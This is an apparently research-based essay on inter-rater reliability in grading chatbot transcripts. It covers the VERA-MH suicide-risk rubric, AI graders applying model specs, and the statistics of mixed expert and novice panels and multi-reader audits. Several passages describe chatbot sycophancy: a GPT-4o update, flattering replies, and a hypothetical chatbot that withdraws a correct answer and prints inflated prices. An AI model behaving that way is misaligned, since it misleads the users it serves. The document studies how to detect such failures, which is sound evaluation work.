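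Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*, describe an early attempt to have clinicians apply the rubric. Fifteen licensed clinicians rated 75 conversations, with at least three clinicians rating each conversation. They labeled each dimension "best practice", "neutral", "missed opportunity", "actively damaging" or "not relevant". The clinicians had only limited training in using these labels.

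When two clinicians rated the same conversation on the same dimension, they gave different ratings 57% of the time. They agreed most often on whether the chatbot had detected the risk (48%) and least often on whether it had taken appropriate action (36%).

The clinicians' agreement was 43%, close to what chance would produce. They chose "best practice" for 46% of ratings and "actively damaging" for 7%. Depending on how the other 47% divided between the remaining categories, chance agreement was between 33% and 44%, so chance-corrected agreement was between about 0 and 0.15.

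Belli and colleagues attribute the disagreement to limited training and response options that were not clear enough. The analysis had already treated the most obvious pair to confuse, "neutral" and "missed opportunity", as the same answer, so the clinicians must also have disagreed about something larger, such as how good a reply has to be to count as best practice.

### The second round

Spring Health then rewrote the rubric. The new ratings were "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant". Clinicians now filled in a form of 30 specific items, each with a definition or brief guidance, instead of choosing a rating from general descriptions. The most serious problem recorded on a dimension determined its rating, so a single item indicating high potential for harm gave the dimension that rating, whatever the chatbot did well.

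Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe a later version as a flow chart of up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. Within each dimension, the questions start with the most serious failures. A "yes" means the failure occurred. That settles the rating, and the grader moves on to the next dimension. The chatbot earns "best practice" only if the grader reaches the end without finding a problem. This design lets developers see which question kept their chatbot from the top rating.

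Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested the 30-item form on 90 new conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The six raters were licensed clinicians with 8 to 21 years of experience. After training and calibration, one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot was in it. The researchers calculated agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the raters general feedback.

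Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, with an uncertainty range of 0.71 to 0.82. Across 90 conversations, five dimensions and three pairs of raters, 229 of the 1,350 pairs of ratings differed. This was 17%, down from 57% in the first round.

Bentley and colleagues write that the clinicians disagreed 25% of the time, which is the share of items on which the three were not unanimous (114 of 450, from 90 conversations rated on five dimensions). When two raters agree and the third differs, the whole item counts as a disagreement, but only two of its three pairs differ. The first round's 57% was a share of pairs, so the comparable figure here is 17% of pairs.

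Many of the remaining disagreements were extreme. In 63 of the 229, one clinician's rating was "best practice" and the other's was "high potential for harm". Only 51 were between "best practice" and "suboptimal", although that distinction seems much easier to dispute. The scoring rule helps explain this, because if two clinicians disagree only on whether the chatbot failed to give a crisis number, that item alone can move the rating from best to worst. Bentley and colleagues list this among the study's limitations.

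Even very consistent raters will sometimes disagree under such a rule. The form averages six items per dimension. If two clinicians gave the same answer to each item 97% of the time, and their differences were unrelated from item to item, they would match on all six only 83% of the time. This calculation is simplified, because on the real form some different answers lead to the same rating. A team with a rule like this should measure agreement on the items as well as on the final ratings, since a few badly worded items could be causing most of the disagreements.

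### How much of this was the rubric?

Belli and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that the question-by-question structure made clinicians more consistent with one another, citing the study of 90 conversations. That study can't show this by itself, because nobody in it used the old rubric. Between the two rounds, Spring Health also changed the form, training, raters and conversations, and introduced feedback, any of which could have raised agreement.

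The feedback is probably not the main reason for the high agreement. Alpha was already 0.81 after the first 30 conversations, before the raters had received any feedback on their ratings. It then fell slightly, to 0.78 after 60 conversations and 0.77 after all 90. The feedback may still have stopped the raters' judgments from diverging, but Bentley and colleagues point out that they could not test this.

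The choice of raters may matter more. All six worked for Spring Health, four as team leads. People who share an employer's procedures for handling suicide risk may agree even without a rubric. The conversations could also have affected agreement, since the clinicians had been less consistent in practice sessions when a chatbot gave long replies that did several things at once.

Another team could find this out without much difficulty, because the conversations, the ratings and the successive versions of the rubric are all public. The team could recruit clinicians from several employers, give half of them an old version of the rubric and half a new one, and train half of each group. If everyone rated the same 90 conversations, the team could estimate the effects of the rubric and the training separately.

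### Why the clinicians agreed and the psychiatrists did not

The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* also had a rubric and a calibration session, but they agreed poorly on every factor. They disagreed most clearly about whether a chatbot has to say it is an AI, which one required and another did not.

VERA-MH's written criteria rate a chatbot "suboptimal but low potential for harm" if it never discloses its AI status or reminds the user of it. One psychiatrist saw nothing wrong with such answers and the other put them near the bottom of the scale, so neither would have chosen this rule. But both could have applied it, and they would then have given the same rating.

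The rule also separates two faults that the psychiatrists' rubric put at the same level. In VERA-MH, a missing disclosure is suboptimal, while diagnosing the user has high potential for harm.

Jafari and colleagues observe that psychiatry's consensus guidelines are for clinicians who treat a patient over time and don't translate directly into ratings of a chatbot's text. The psychiatrists in their study had to do much of that translation in their heads. Spring Health did it beforehand, using research, clinical guidelines, and comments from outside clinicians, AI developers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts.

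Other differences make the contrast between the studies look larger than it is. VERA-MH covers only suicide risk, whereas the psychiatrists judged responses on topics ranging from ADHD to hallucinations. The VERA-MH conversations also varied more in quality, which tends to raise measured agreement. In VERA-MH, 31% of the clinicians' ratings were "best practice" and 24% were "high potential for harm", while most of the answers the psychiatrists read scored near the safe end of the harm scales.

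The alphas are not directly comparable either. Jafari and colleagues calculated one for each factor, but the 0.77 pools all five VERA-MH dimensions. Pooling can raise alpha if the dimensions tend to get different ratings. Suppose every clinician rated every chatbot "best practice" on detecting risk and "high potential for harm" on asking about it. The pooled alpha for those two dimensions would be 1, even though the clinicians had not distinguished one conversation from another. Bentley and colleagues found that agreement varied between dimensions, and that the uncertainty ranges were wider for individual dimensions than for the overall figure.

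The clinicians' agreement does not show that the disclosure rule is right, because they could have agreed equally well on a rule that chatbots must never mention being an AI. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled consensus on best practice and that the guidance could change dramatically. To test the rule, researchers would have to follow what people in crisis do after a chatbot reminds them that it is an AI.

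### Yes-or-no verdicts and graded scores

VERA-MH replaced a judgement of overall quality with narrow questions, many of which have only two answers. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) suggests that this could help graders agree, though its evidence is thin. Five people graded 73 replies by Google's Gemini models to prompts designed to invite sycophancy. They agreed moderately on whether a reply was sycophantic (kappa of 0.58, averaged over pairs of graders) but poorly on how sycophantic it was on a scale from 1 to 5 (0.21).

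Keough cautions that the five graders included Keough and three relatives, and were not blind to the study's hypotheses. The 0.58 also leaves out one of the ten pairs, because one grader in it gave the same label to all 18 replies the two shared. Counting that pair as zero lowers the average to 0.52. An earlier version of the paper reported agreement of 0.71 among three main graders, which Keough withdrew after failing to reproduce it. That figure seems to have come from just 18 replies and to have left out a fourth grader who agreed with no one, an exclusion that would nearly always raise agreement.

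Some of the gap between 0.58 and 0.21 may come from how kappa is calculated. In its basic form, kappa counts scores of 2 and 3 as just as much of a disagreement as scores of 1 and 5. The replies were also unusually hard to grade, because Keough had favoured ones on which an AI grader's repeated scores varied widely. Agreement on ordinary replies could be higher on either kind of question.

*RubricsTree* (2026) reports larger differences in a test of AI graders of health assistants against six medical experts. An existing method, which scored answers against broad principles, agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.431, while a tree of narrow yes-or-no criteria reached 0.787. On questions about users' health data, agreement rose from 0.567 to a perfect 1. These figures compare an AI grader with experts, so they don't show that the experts would agree more with one another if they used the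 tree. The tree was also more specific than the principles, which may have helped as much as the yes-or-no format.

A yes-or-no verdict can leave out how bad a failure was, or miss a different failure in the same reply. Keough's AI grader passed any reply in which the model refused or challenged the request. Of the 8,830 replies in the full study, 1,658 (19%) passed even though the same AI grader had scored their sycophancy at 3 or higher. A model can turn down a request and still flatter the person who made it. One remedy is to ask graders about refusal and flattery separately, and about severity only after they have flagged something.

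A five-point scale may also record less detail than it seems to. Keough's rubric described scores of 1, 3 and 5 but left 2 and 4 undefined. When four AI models used it to score sycophancy, each chose 2 or 4 in fewer than 4% of its votes, so they were effectively using a three-point scale. A team that wants graders to use five levels should describe all five and check that it can explain how each one differs from the next.

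### Tagging signs before judging

A rubric can also separate noticing from judging. Potts and Sudhof used signal tags to do this, and compared three ways of judging 10,000 conversations. The table shows agreement (kappa) between two AI graders, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on whether and how visibly a conversation failed, and on which of eight types of hidden failure it contained.

| What the graders read | Whether it failed | Type of hidden failure |
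|---|---|---|
| The transcript | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| The transcript and a report of the tagged signals | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| The report only | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Graders agreed more when they had the shared report than when they didn't, and they agreed most when they did not see the transcript. The report pooled tags from three AI models and marked where they agreed, so it had already combined any differences in what the models detected.

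Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.77 when the transcript was added back. The transcript may have distracted the graders with irrelevant detail, or it may have contained important evidence, missing from the report, that only one grader used. In the second case, graders without the transcript agreed more because neither could see the problem. High agreement mattered most to Potts and Sudhof because they were studying broad patterns, but someone looking for individual missed failures would need to know which explanation is right.

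The jacket conversation shows how a report could mislead graders. A model tagging signals might record that the user disagreed and that the AI acknowledged a correction. Both tags are reasonable, but together they suggest that the AI made a mistake and fixed it. Every grader who read only those tags could pass the conversation. Anyone using this method on subtle failures should let graders check the transcript, and should include tags for whether the first answer was correct and whether the user gave a reason for the change.

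### Calibration sessions

Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2025) measured agreement before and after calibration sessions in *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production*, a study outside AI safety. Two annotators with experience teaching English labelled mistakes in three batches. Between batches, they discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. The table shows how often their labels matched exactly.

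| Decision | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of mistake | 63% | 69% | 76% |
| Whether a general rule covers it | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Whether the suggested edit is a correction or a hint | 62% | 70% | 80% |
| Which words to highlight | 18% | 52% | 54% |

Alpha for the type of mistake rose from 0.60 to 0.68 and then to 0.79. There was no comparison group, so practice alone could have produced the improvement. Both annotators were co-authors of the paper, and two people who keep talking to each other may come to share an understanding that nobody else could get from the guidelines.

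The best evidence that the revisions themselves mattered comes from the highlighting decision. After the first batch, the annotators substantially rewrote the instructions on which words to highlight. Agreement on that decision rose by 33 percentage points in the next batch, while agreement on the other three decisions rose by between 4 and 8. Practice and discussion should have helped with all four, so the new instructions are a plausible reason that highlighting improved so much more, although it also started much lower and had more room to improve.

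A calibration session is therefore most useful when it leads to a change in the written rules. If two graders of the jacket conversation discover that one of them counts fifteen years in retail as evidence, they can agree to ignore it, but a grader who joins next month won't know. Adding "credentials do not count" to question 3 gives every grader the same rule. A team can check whether its rules are complete by giving them to someone who missed the discussions and seeing whether that person agrees with the other graders.

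Discussion doesn't always resolve disagreement. Potts and Sudhof had their two AI graders compare verdicts on 1,000 conversations and refine their approach together under supervision. The models still never reached satisfactory agreement when working straight from transcripts, so the researchers turned to tagging. Discussion can also lead graders to conform, for instance if a confident grader persuades a colleague that the chatbot in the jacket conversation was only being polite.

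### Rules that need interpreting

AI graders often have to apply long published documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI graders checked 5,000 responses against it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Agreement among the three was 0.42 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders.

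Claude was clearly stricter than the other two, but strictness explains only part of the disagreement. Gemini and o3 flagged almost the same share of responses, yet they gave different verdicts on 23% of them. If the only difference had been a slightly higher threshold for one of them, they would have disagreed on about 1%. The researchers examined the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the principles rather than oversight or error.

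One such disagreement was over whether a model breaks the rule on being factual by deliberately giving only part of the information. In another case, o3 flagged an educational answer for lacking an explicit disclaimer about financial advice. These cases resemble the psychiatrists' dispute, although these graders were AI models reading the same published document. A principle that sounds clear can still be hard to apply to a case its writers did not discuss.

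Some graders can also remain stricter or more lenient than others whichever document they apply. In *SpecEval* (2025), three AI models judged compliance with specifications from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more generous than average for nearly every model and specification, while GPT-4.1 tended to be the strictest. These gaps changed little between specifications. A general document about good behaviour evidently does not set a threshold the way an explicit decision rule can.

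Turning a long document into short checks can introduce mistakes. When *BMMS* (2026) tested models' compliance with such documents, a person reviewing the checks found that some had lost a qualifying clause. One rule made an exception for cases where obeying it would enable a more severe harm, but its check kept only the prohibition. Another rule concerned instructions from other AI agents, and its check omitted the statement that a model need not follow them and should use context to decide. Graders who apply the shortened rules will flag behaviour that the full rules allow. They may still agree closely with each other, because the shortened rules leave out exceptions, which are often the hardest part of a rule to apply.

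The choice of grader still affected the results in *BMMS*. On 40 tests of whether GPT-4o broke the firmest rules in its own specification, the main AI grader found violations in 35%, a Google model in 22.5% and an OpenAI model in 42.5%. But the three graders ranked the tested models in almost the same order, differing only on two models whose scores were 0.02 apart. Someone choosing between models could rely on that ranking, but a regulator who wanted to know how often GPT-4o breaks its rules would get a different answer from each grader.

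### Past cases as a guide

Graders can also deal with vague rules by looking at how earlier cases were decided, as courts do. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) compared this approach with written guidelines in a controlled experiment. Members of three Reddit communities decided whether to keep or remove comments, and two groups of online workers rated the toxicity of social media posts. Some participants used the usual guidelines. Others saw 15 similar past cases with their outcomes and marked which ones applied, and the cases they marked determined the decision.

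Past cases made people more accurate in four of the five communities, by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points. AI models gained 20.8 to 32.9 points in the same four. In the fifth, AmItheAsshole, the difference could have been chance for both people and models. Chen and Zhang suggest that this community's tolerance of ambiguous comments left less for past cases to clarify.

In those four groups, the cases helped only when they were binding. Participants who had read the same cases also gave their own final decisions, which were not reliably more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. The reverse was true in AmItheAsshole, where participants' own decisions were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines. Adding a few examples to a rubric may therefore do little to improve accuracy if graders can still follow their own instincts.

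Chen and Zhang measured accuracy, not agreement between graders, and counted a decision as correct if it matched the group's recorded judgements. The past cases came from the same records. Requiring graders to follow those cases should therefore help them reproduce the group's standard, but they would also reproduce any mistakes the group makes consistently. If a team has always judged giving in to a polite user to be good manners, new graders who follow its past verdicts will pass the jacket conversation.

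For subtle AI failures, precedents seem most useful when a short rule doesn't settle a case. Suppose the shopkeeper had said, "We did this last year and the prices came out right." Question 3 asks for a new fact that bears on the answer, and graders could reasonably disagree about whether this counts as one. The team could decide the case once, record the decision and its reasons, and show both to graders when a similar case comes up. It would also need to revisit the decision if it turned out to be wrong.

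### Failures nobody foresaw

A checklist covers only the failures its writers thought of. In VERA-MH's flow chart, a chatbot is rated "best practice" if it avoids every fault on the list, so every grader could give the top rating to a new kind of dangerous reply. The flow chart also records only the first fault in each dimension. This saves time, but developers who fix that fault may then find another in the same dimension. Belli and colleagues note that graders could instead answer every question if a team wanted a full list of faults.

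The jacket checklist has gaps too. Suppose the chatbot never withdraws the correct sum but stops mentioning the problem after the shopkeeper objects. When the shopkeeper then asks for new price labels, it prints them with 20% added to the sale price. It hasn't contradicted itself or given any advice, so a literal-minded grader would answer "no" to question 2 and pass the conversation. A grader without the checklist might have noticed the wrong prices.

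The form should end with an open question, such as "Is anything else wrong with this conversation?", so that graders can report problems the fixed items don't cover. These reports are candidates for new rules. A form with only yes-or-no boxes would have had no place for the OpenAI testers' remark that the sycophantic GPT-4o update felt slightly off. Graders will probably agree less on the open question than on the fixed items, so it should not count towards the same agreement figure.

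## Panels that mix levels of experience

Experts are expensive, so a team might give each transcript to one expert and two novices. The team can then average their scores if they grade on a scale, or take a vote if they grade pass/fail. Averaging usually makes scores more repeatable, but a vote can be worse than the expert's verdict alone.

### Averaging scores

Suppose every score is the sum of the item's real quality and an error that differs from grader to grader. If the error includes each grader's overall harshness, as in the agreement version of the ICC, the ICC for one grader is:

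ρ = V(items) / [V(items) + V(error)]

Averaging the scores of k graders doesn't change the variance that comes from the items. If the graders' errors are unrelated, it divides the error variance by k. The ICC of the average is therefore:

ρₖ = V(items) / [V(items) + V(error)/k] = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910, estimates the reliability of several graders' average score from the reliability of a single grader. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, the ICC for a single psychiatrist was 0.269 when the researchers pooled all eight factors. For the average of three psychiatrists, the formula gives (3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or 0.525, which matches the figure in the paper.

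The formula can also show how many graders a team needs to reach a target ICC, R:

k = R(1 − ρ) / [ρ(1 − R)]

A target of 0.80 would take 11 psychiatrists. On the disclaimer factor, where the single-rater ICC was only 0.087, it would take 42.

Eleven psychiatrists are probably too few even for a typical factor. Pooling the factors counts the differences between their average scores as real differences between items, which tends to raise the ICC. The eight separate ICCs average 0.21, and a factor with that ICC would need 16 psychiatrists. The formula also assumes that new psychiatrists would resemble the first three as a group, which is hard to know from three people.

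### A reliable average of opposed standards

If a strict psychiatrist gives a 2 for a missing disclaimer and a lenient one gives a 4, the average is a 3 that neither chose. A larger panel only makes that average more repeatable. If psychiatrists split evenly between the two scores, the average from a panel of 42 has a standard error of about 0.15, so another panel of that size would get nearly the same result.

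The average also depends on whom the team recruits. If the team recruited three strict psychiatrists for every lenient one, the average would be 2.5 and just as reliable. Jafari and colleagues therefore describe averaging as a policy choice, because it affects which mistakes an AI system makes and which patients bear the risk.

A vote at least produces a verdict that somebody on the panel gave. *Making better decisions in groups*, a review of research on group decisions, notes that majority rule may seem the fairest method when members want very different things. But a majority vote adopts whichever standard has more supporters on the panel, and adding experts or novices can't show that this standard is right. Voting is easier to justify when the question has a correct answer, such as whether the chatbot in the jacket conversation contradicted its own sum.

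### When novices outvote an expert

Suppose an expert is right about 90% of transcripts, two novices are each right about 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if the expert is right and at least one novice agrees, which happens 0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) = 75.6% of the time. It is also right if the expert is wrong and both novices are right, which adds 0.1 × 0.6² = 3.6%. The total is 79%, so the team would do better to use the expert's grades alone. The table compares this panel with one whose novices are right 80% of the time.

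| | Novices at 60% | Novices at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Novices overrule a correct expert | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Novices overrule a mistaken expert | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| Majority is right | 79.2% | 92.8% |
| Expert alone is right | 90.0% | 90.0% |

The two novices improve on this expert only if each is right more than 75% of the time.

A panel's overall accuracy can hide how many subtle failures it misses. Suppose one expert catches 70% of them and two novices catch 30% each, while all three wrongly flag 10% of acceptable transcripts. A majority vote will wrongly flag only 3% of acceptable transcripts, but it will catch 38% of the subtle failures, little more than half of what the expert catches alone. A team searching for missed failures should therefore follow up every flag, including those the majority rejects.

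### Weighting the votes

A team that knows how accurate its graders are can give the better ones more weight. Suppose failures and acceptable transcripts are equally common, so the odds of a failure start at 1 to 1. A grader who is right with probability p flags a failure with probability p and an acceptable transcript with probability 1 − p. A flag from this grader therefore multiplies the odds of a failure by p/(1 − p), and a pass divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each grader's vote has a weight of:

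w = log[p / (1 − p)]

The panel flags the transcript if the graders who flagged it have more total weight than those who passed it. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) credits this rule to a 1982 paper by Nitzan and Paroush and gives a short proof that no other rule makes fewer mistakes. When graders split, either those who flagged the transcript are right or those who passed it are, and the weighted vote always chooses the more probable of the two.

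An expert who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. Two novices who are right 80% of the time have 1.39 each, or 2.77 together, so they should overrule the expert when they agree, and a simple majority is the best rule for that panel. Two novices at 60% have only 0.81 together, so their panel should always follow the expert. It would take six such novices, all in agreement, to justify overruling the expert.

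If failures are rare, the starting log-odds are much lower, at −3.18 when 4% of transcripts are failures. Flags from the expert and both 60% novices add only 3.01, so the rule passes the transcript even when all three flag it. That is the most accurate verdict, because the chance of a failure is still only 46%, but it's useless to someone looking for failures. The team has to decide how many false alarms it will accept for each failure it catches, and lower the threshold to match.

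A grader's flags and passes sometimes should also have different weights. If a grader catches 50% of failures and wrongly flags only 7% of acceptable transcripts, a flag is strong evidence of failure, with a weight of log(0.50/0.07), or about 2.0. A pass has a weight of only 0.6, because the grader misses half of all failures.

These weights are only as good as the estimates of accuracy. A novice who gets all ten items right on a screening test has an estimated accuracy of 100% and so an infinite weight. For short tests, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. But it undervalues an outstanding expert. An expert at 99% gets a weight of 0.49, while two novices at 80% get 0.60 together and can overrule the expert, which lowers the panel's accuracy from 99% to 96%.

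### When graders share mistakes

All these calculations assume that graders make unrelated mistakes. If the two novices at 80% learned from the same flawed guide and always gave the same verdict, they would win every vote, and the panel would be right 80% of the time instead of 93%. Even a correlation of 0.22 between the novices' mistakes would cancel the panel's advantage over the expert.

Novices can also share mistakes with the expert. If both novices are wrong whenever the expert is wrong, they can never correct the expert but will sometimes overrule a correct verdict. The panel is then right 89% of the time, slightly less often than the expert alone.

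Shared mistakes make the log-odds weights wrong too. Two novices who always agree provide no more evidence than one, so their combined weight should be 1.39 rather than 2.77. That is less than the expert's 2.20, so the team should follow the expert.

AI graders often share mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine of them on 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their mistakes had been unrelated, this would have happened less than once. The study converts the average correlation between the graders' errors, r, into an equivalent number of independent graders:

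effective graders = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

With nine graders and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding graders with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI graders were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Model family, prompt style and training offered no simple explanation for the shared errors, although family mattered in one dataset. So a team can't assume that AI models from different companies will make different mistakes.

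The best argument for mixing kinds of experience among human graders is that it might make their votes more independent. An accountant and a heavy chatbot user, for example, might miss different failures more often than two accountants would. But mixing also tends to widen the gap in accuracy between the best and worst members, and the novices with 60% accuracy show how much that can hurt a panel's accuracy.

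### What happened when researchers pooled doctors' diagnoses

Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016) tested this trade-off in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, using more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. They combined the diagnoses either by majority vote or by following the most confident doctor. With both methods, groups beat their best member only if the members were about equally accurate. When accuracy differed too much, the combined diagnosis was worse than the best doctor's. According to *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Society's account of the study, this was true for groups of different sizes and for best members of different ability.

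A later study, *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (Kurvers, de Zoete and colleagues, 2018), estimated how large a difference is too large. It used readings of spinal images by chiropractors, chiropractic radiologists and medical radiologists. The researchers formed every possible group of three and measured accuracy with Youden's index, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. They chose the best reader on 70% of the images and compared that person with the majority on the other 30%, so that the best reader was not judged on the images used to choose them.

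The majority generally beat the best reader when the three readers' indices differed by less than 0.17 on average, and lost when they differed by more. This is close to the break-even point of 0.20 that the simple calculation gives for an expert at 90% accuracy and two novices at 75%, if each grader is equally accurate on failures and acceptable transcripts. With novices at 60%, the indices differ by 0.40 on average and the majority loses. With novices at 80%, the difference is 0.13 and the majority wins.

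A majority vote can still be useful when it does worse than the best reader, because the team may not know who the best reader is. For the X-rays, the majority's index was better than the average member's in all 250 simulated groups of each size, and the largest improvement came from going from one reader to three. The images contained far more abnormalities than those in ordinary practice, where the size of the improvement may be different.

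*Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) shows that two doctors of similar accuracy can beat one. The study used 1,572 online teaching cases and counted an answer as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top three. For cases in the specialists' own field, specialists were right 66.3% of the time, individual non-specialists 63.9%, and pairs of non-specialists 77.7%. Because the specialists were barely better than individual non-specialists, the result doesn't show that two novices can beat a much better expert, so it doesn't contradict the warning about mixed ability.

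Seniority was also a poor guide to accuracy. In the full set of cases, residents and fellows scored 65.5% and fully trained attending physicians scored 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups of nine did about equally well with or without attending physicians.

*Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024) tested whether groups of GPs should defer to their most experienced member. It simulated groups of three to nine from the independent diagnoses of 260 British GPs who had read written cases and 30 who had examined actors playing patients. Choosing the most common diagnosis was more accurate than the average GP, while following the most experienced member generally lowered accuracy. A panel should therefore weight graders by their results on tests of the task itself, because job title and years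 of service may be poor guides to who is right.

### Estimating accuracy without reference labels

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method for teams that have plenty of verdicts but no reference labels. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that their model assumes every item has one true label and that graders answer independently given that label. Each grader has a "confusion matrix", a table of how often they give each verdict for each true label. For pass/fail grading, the table reduces to a hit rate and a false-alarm rate.

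*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the calculation. A team can start with the majority verdicts as provisional labels and use them to estimate each grader's error rates. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each transcript is a failure, giving more weight to graders who seem reliable. The team re-estimates the error rates from the new probabilities and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

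It may seem impossible to learn who is right only from who agrees with whom. A simplified case shows how it can work. If two graders are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ on both kinds of transcript, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Writing a for how often they agree, this gives:

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three graders form three pairs, so their agreement rates give three equations for three unknown accuracies. An expert at 90% and a novice at 80% will agree 74% of the time, and two such novices will agree 68% of the time. If p is the expert's accuracy, then (2p − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.36 = 0.64, so p is either 0.9 or 0.1. To rule out 0.1, which would mean the novices are right only 20% of the time, the team has to assume that its graders usually do better than chance. With that assumption, it can recover the expert's accuracy without any reference labels.

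The method misjudges graders' accuracy when most of them share a mistake. Suppose the two novices always give the same verdict. Each still agrees with the expert 74% of the time, but they agree with each other 100% of the time. The same equations then put the novices' accuracy at 100% and the expert's at 74%, when the true figures are 80% and 90%. If most graders think the chatbot in the jacket conversation was only being polite, the method will label the conversation acceptable and treat the grader who spotted the contradiction as unreliable.

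The Dawid-Skene method can also count a difference in standards as a lack of skill. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to DICES, a collection of safety ratings of AI conversations. The method treated legitimate minority views as annotator error and put most of the probability on "unsafe". The paper doesn't present this as a fault in the algorithm, which Dawid and Skene designed to find one true label for each item.

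Planted failures would help reveal mistakes that graders share. If the team mixes in transcripts whose labels it knows, and keeps those labels fixed when estimating each grader's accuracy, novices who agree on the wrong answer can no longer appear perfectly accurate on those transcripts. This works only if the planted failures include the kind that the graders tend to miss.

### Who dissented in VERA-MH

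Each VERA-MH panel had one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists. Bentley and colleagues report that the panels were not unanimous on 114 ratings. They split two to one on 113 of these, and all three members gave different ratings on the other.

If each member had been equally likely to dissent alone, the psychologist would have done so in about 38 of the 113 splits, but did so in 7. In the other 106, one of the counsellors or therapists disagreed with both colleagues. The final consensus therefore matched the psychologist's rating on 443 of the 450 items, including the three-way split, which the researchers settled with the psychologist's rating.

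The psychologists may have applied the rubric more accurately than their colleagues, and a calculation in the style of Dawid and Skene would estimate that they did. The psychologist agreed with each colleague about 86% of the time, while the two colleagues agreed with each other 76% of the time. If mistakes were independent and spread evenly over the four possible ratings, these figures would imply accuracies of about 99% for the psychologists and about 87% for their colleagues.

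The independence assumption is the weak point, because the psychologists and most of their colleagues could misread part of the rubric in the same way. The psychologists would then still rarely dissent alone, so the count shows that the majority usually agreed with them but does not establish that either was right.

The two extra clinicians made little difference in producing labels. The main AI grader's agreement was 0.81 with the consensus and 0.80 with the psychologist alone. The extra clinicians did add a record of which ratings were open to dispute.

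### Independent votes and discussion

The VERA-MH clinicians rated each conversation separately, so none of them could defer to the psychologist while rating. In a discussion, the most senior person may settle the verdict. Whether this makes the panel less accurate depends on how accurate the other members are. If members' mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote by an expert who is right 90% of the time and two novices who are each right 60% of the time is right 79% of the time, so always deferring to the expert raises accuracy to 90%. If all three members are right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 90% of the time, and deferring to the senior member lowers this to 80%.

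One advantage of discussion over a vote is that graders can share evidence. If only the novice on a panel of three notices that the chatbot's last answer contradicts its first, the other two will outvote the novice. In a discussion, the novice can point to both replies, and the expert can check them in seconds.

Discussion doesn't remove the need for similar ability. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* found that when members could communicate, groups outperformed their best member at detecting targets only if the members' sensitivities were similar. In their work on spinal images, Kurvers and colleagues note that discussion has improved group performance in several fields but can also lead to groupthink, reduced effort and obedience to authority. They didn't know whether discussion would beat a vote on the same images, and suggested comparing the two.

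Until someone does that for AI transcripts, a sensible procedure is for graders to record their verdicts and reasons alone, then discuss the cases where they disagree, with the most junior member speaking first. The team should keep the verdicts from before and after discussion. If most changes move towards the senior member's view, the team can use planted failures to check whether those changes were corrections or deference.

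### Testing the mix

Every panel in VERA-MH had the same mix of graders, so the study can't show whether three psychologists, or three counsellors, would have done better. The medical studies compared different groups, but those groups were diagnosing patients, not grading AI systems.

Researchers could study panels that vote independently without convening any. If experts and novices all graded the same transcripts alone, and every transcript had a reference label, researchers could combine the grades into thousands of simulated panels, as the medical studies did. They could then calculate how many failures are caught and how many false alarms are raised by panels of three experts, three novices and both mixtures. They should also compare each panel with its best member, chosen on a separate set of transcripts.

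Studying the effect of discussion would require real panels, because nobody can simulate who will give way to whom. Researchers could randomly assign graders to panels with different mixes of experience and tell only some panels who the expert is. If those panels are more likely to adopt the expert's first verdict, even when it is wrong, the difference would measure deference.

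## Repeated independent review of the same transcripts

In a multi-rater audit, several graders independently read the same transcripts, and the team follows up every failure that any of them reports. A panel that votes, by contrast, discards any failure that only one member noticed. A second reader may catch what the first overlooked, but extra readers add less if they all tend to overlook the same things.

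### What extra readers find

If three readers each find 25% of failures and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss a given failure 42% of the time (0.75³). Together they find the other 58%.

Now suppose that half the failures are invisible to every reader, perhaps because none has the subject knowledge to spot them, and that each reader finds half of the rest. Each reader still finds 25% overall, so one reader's results would look the same as before. But three readers together find only 44%, and adding more readers can never raise the total above 50%.

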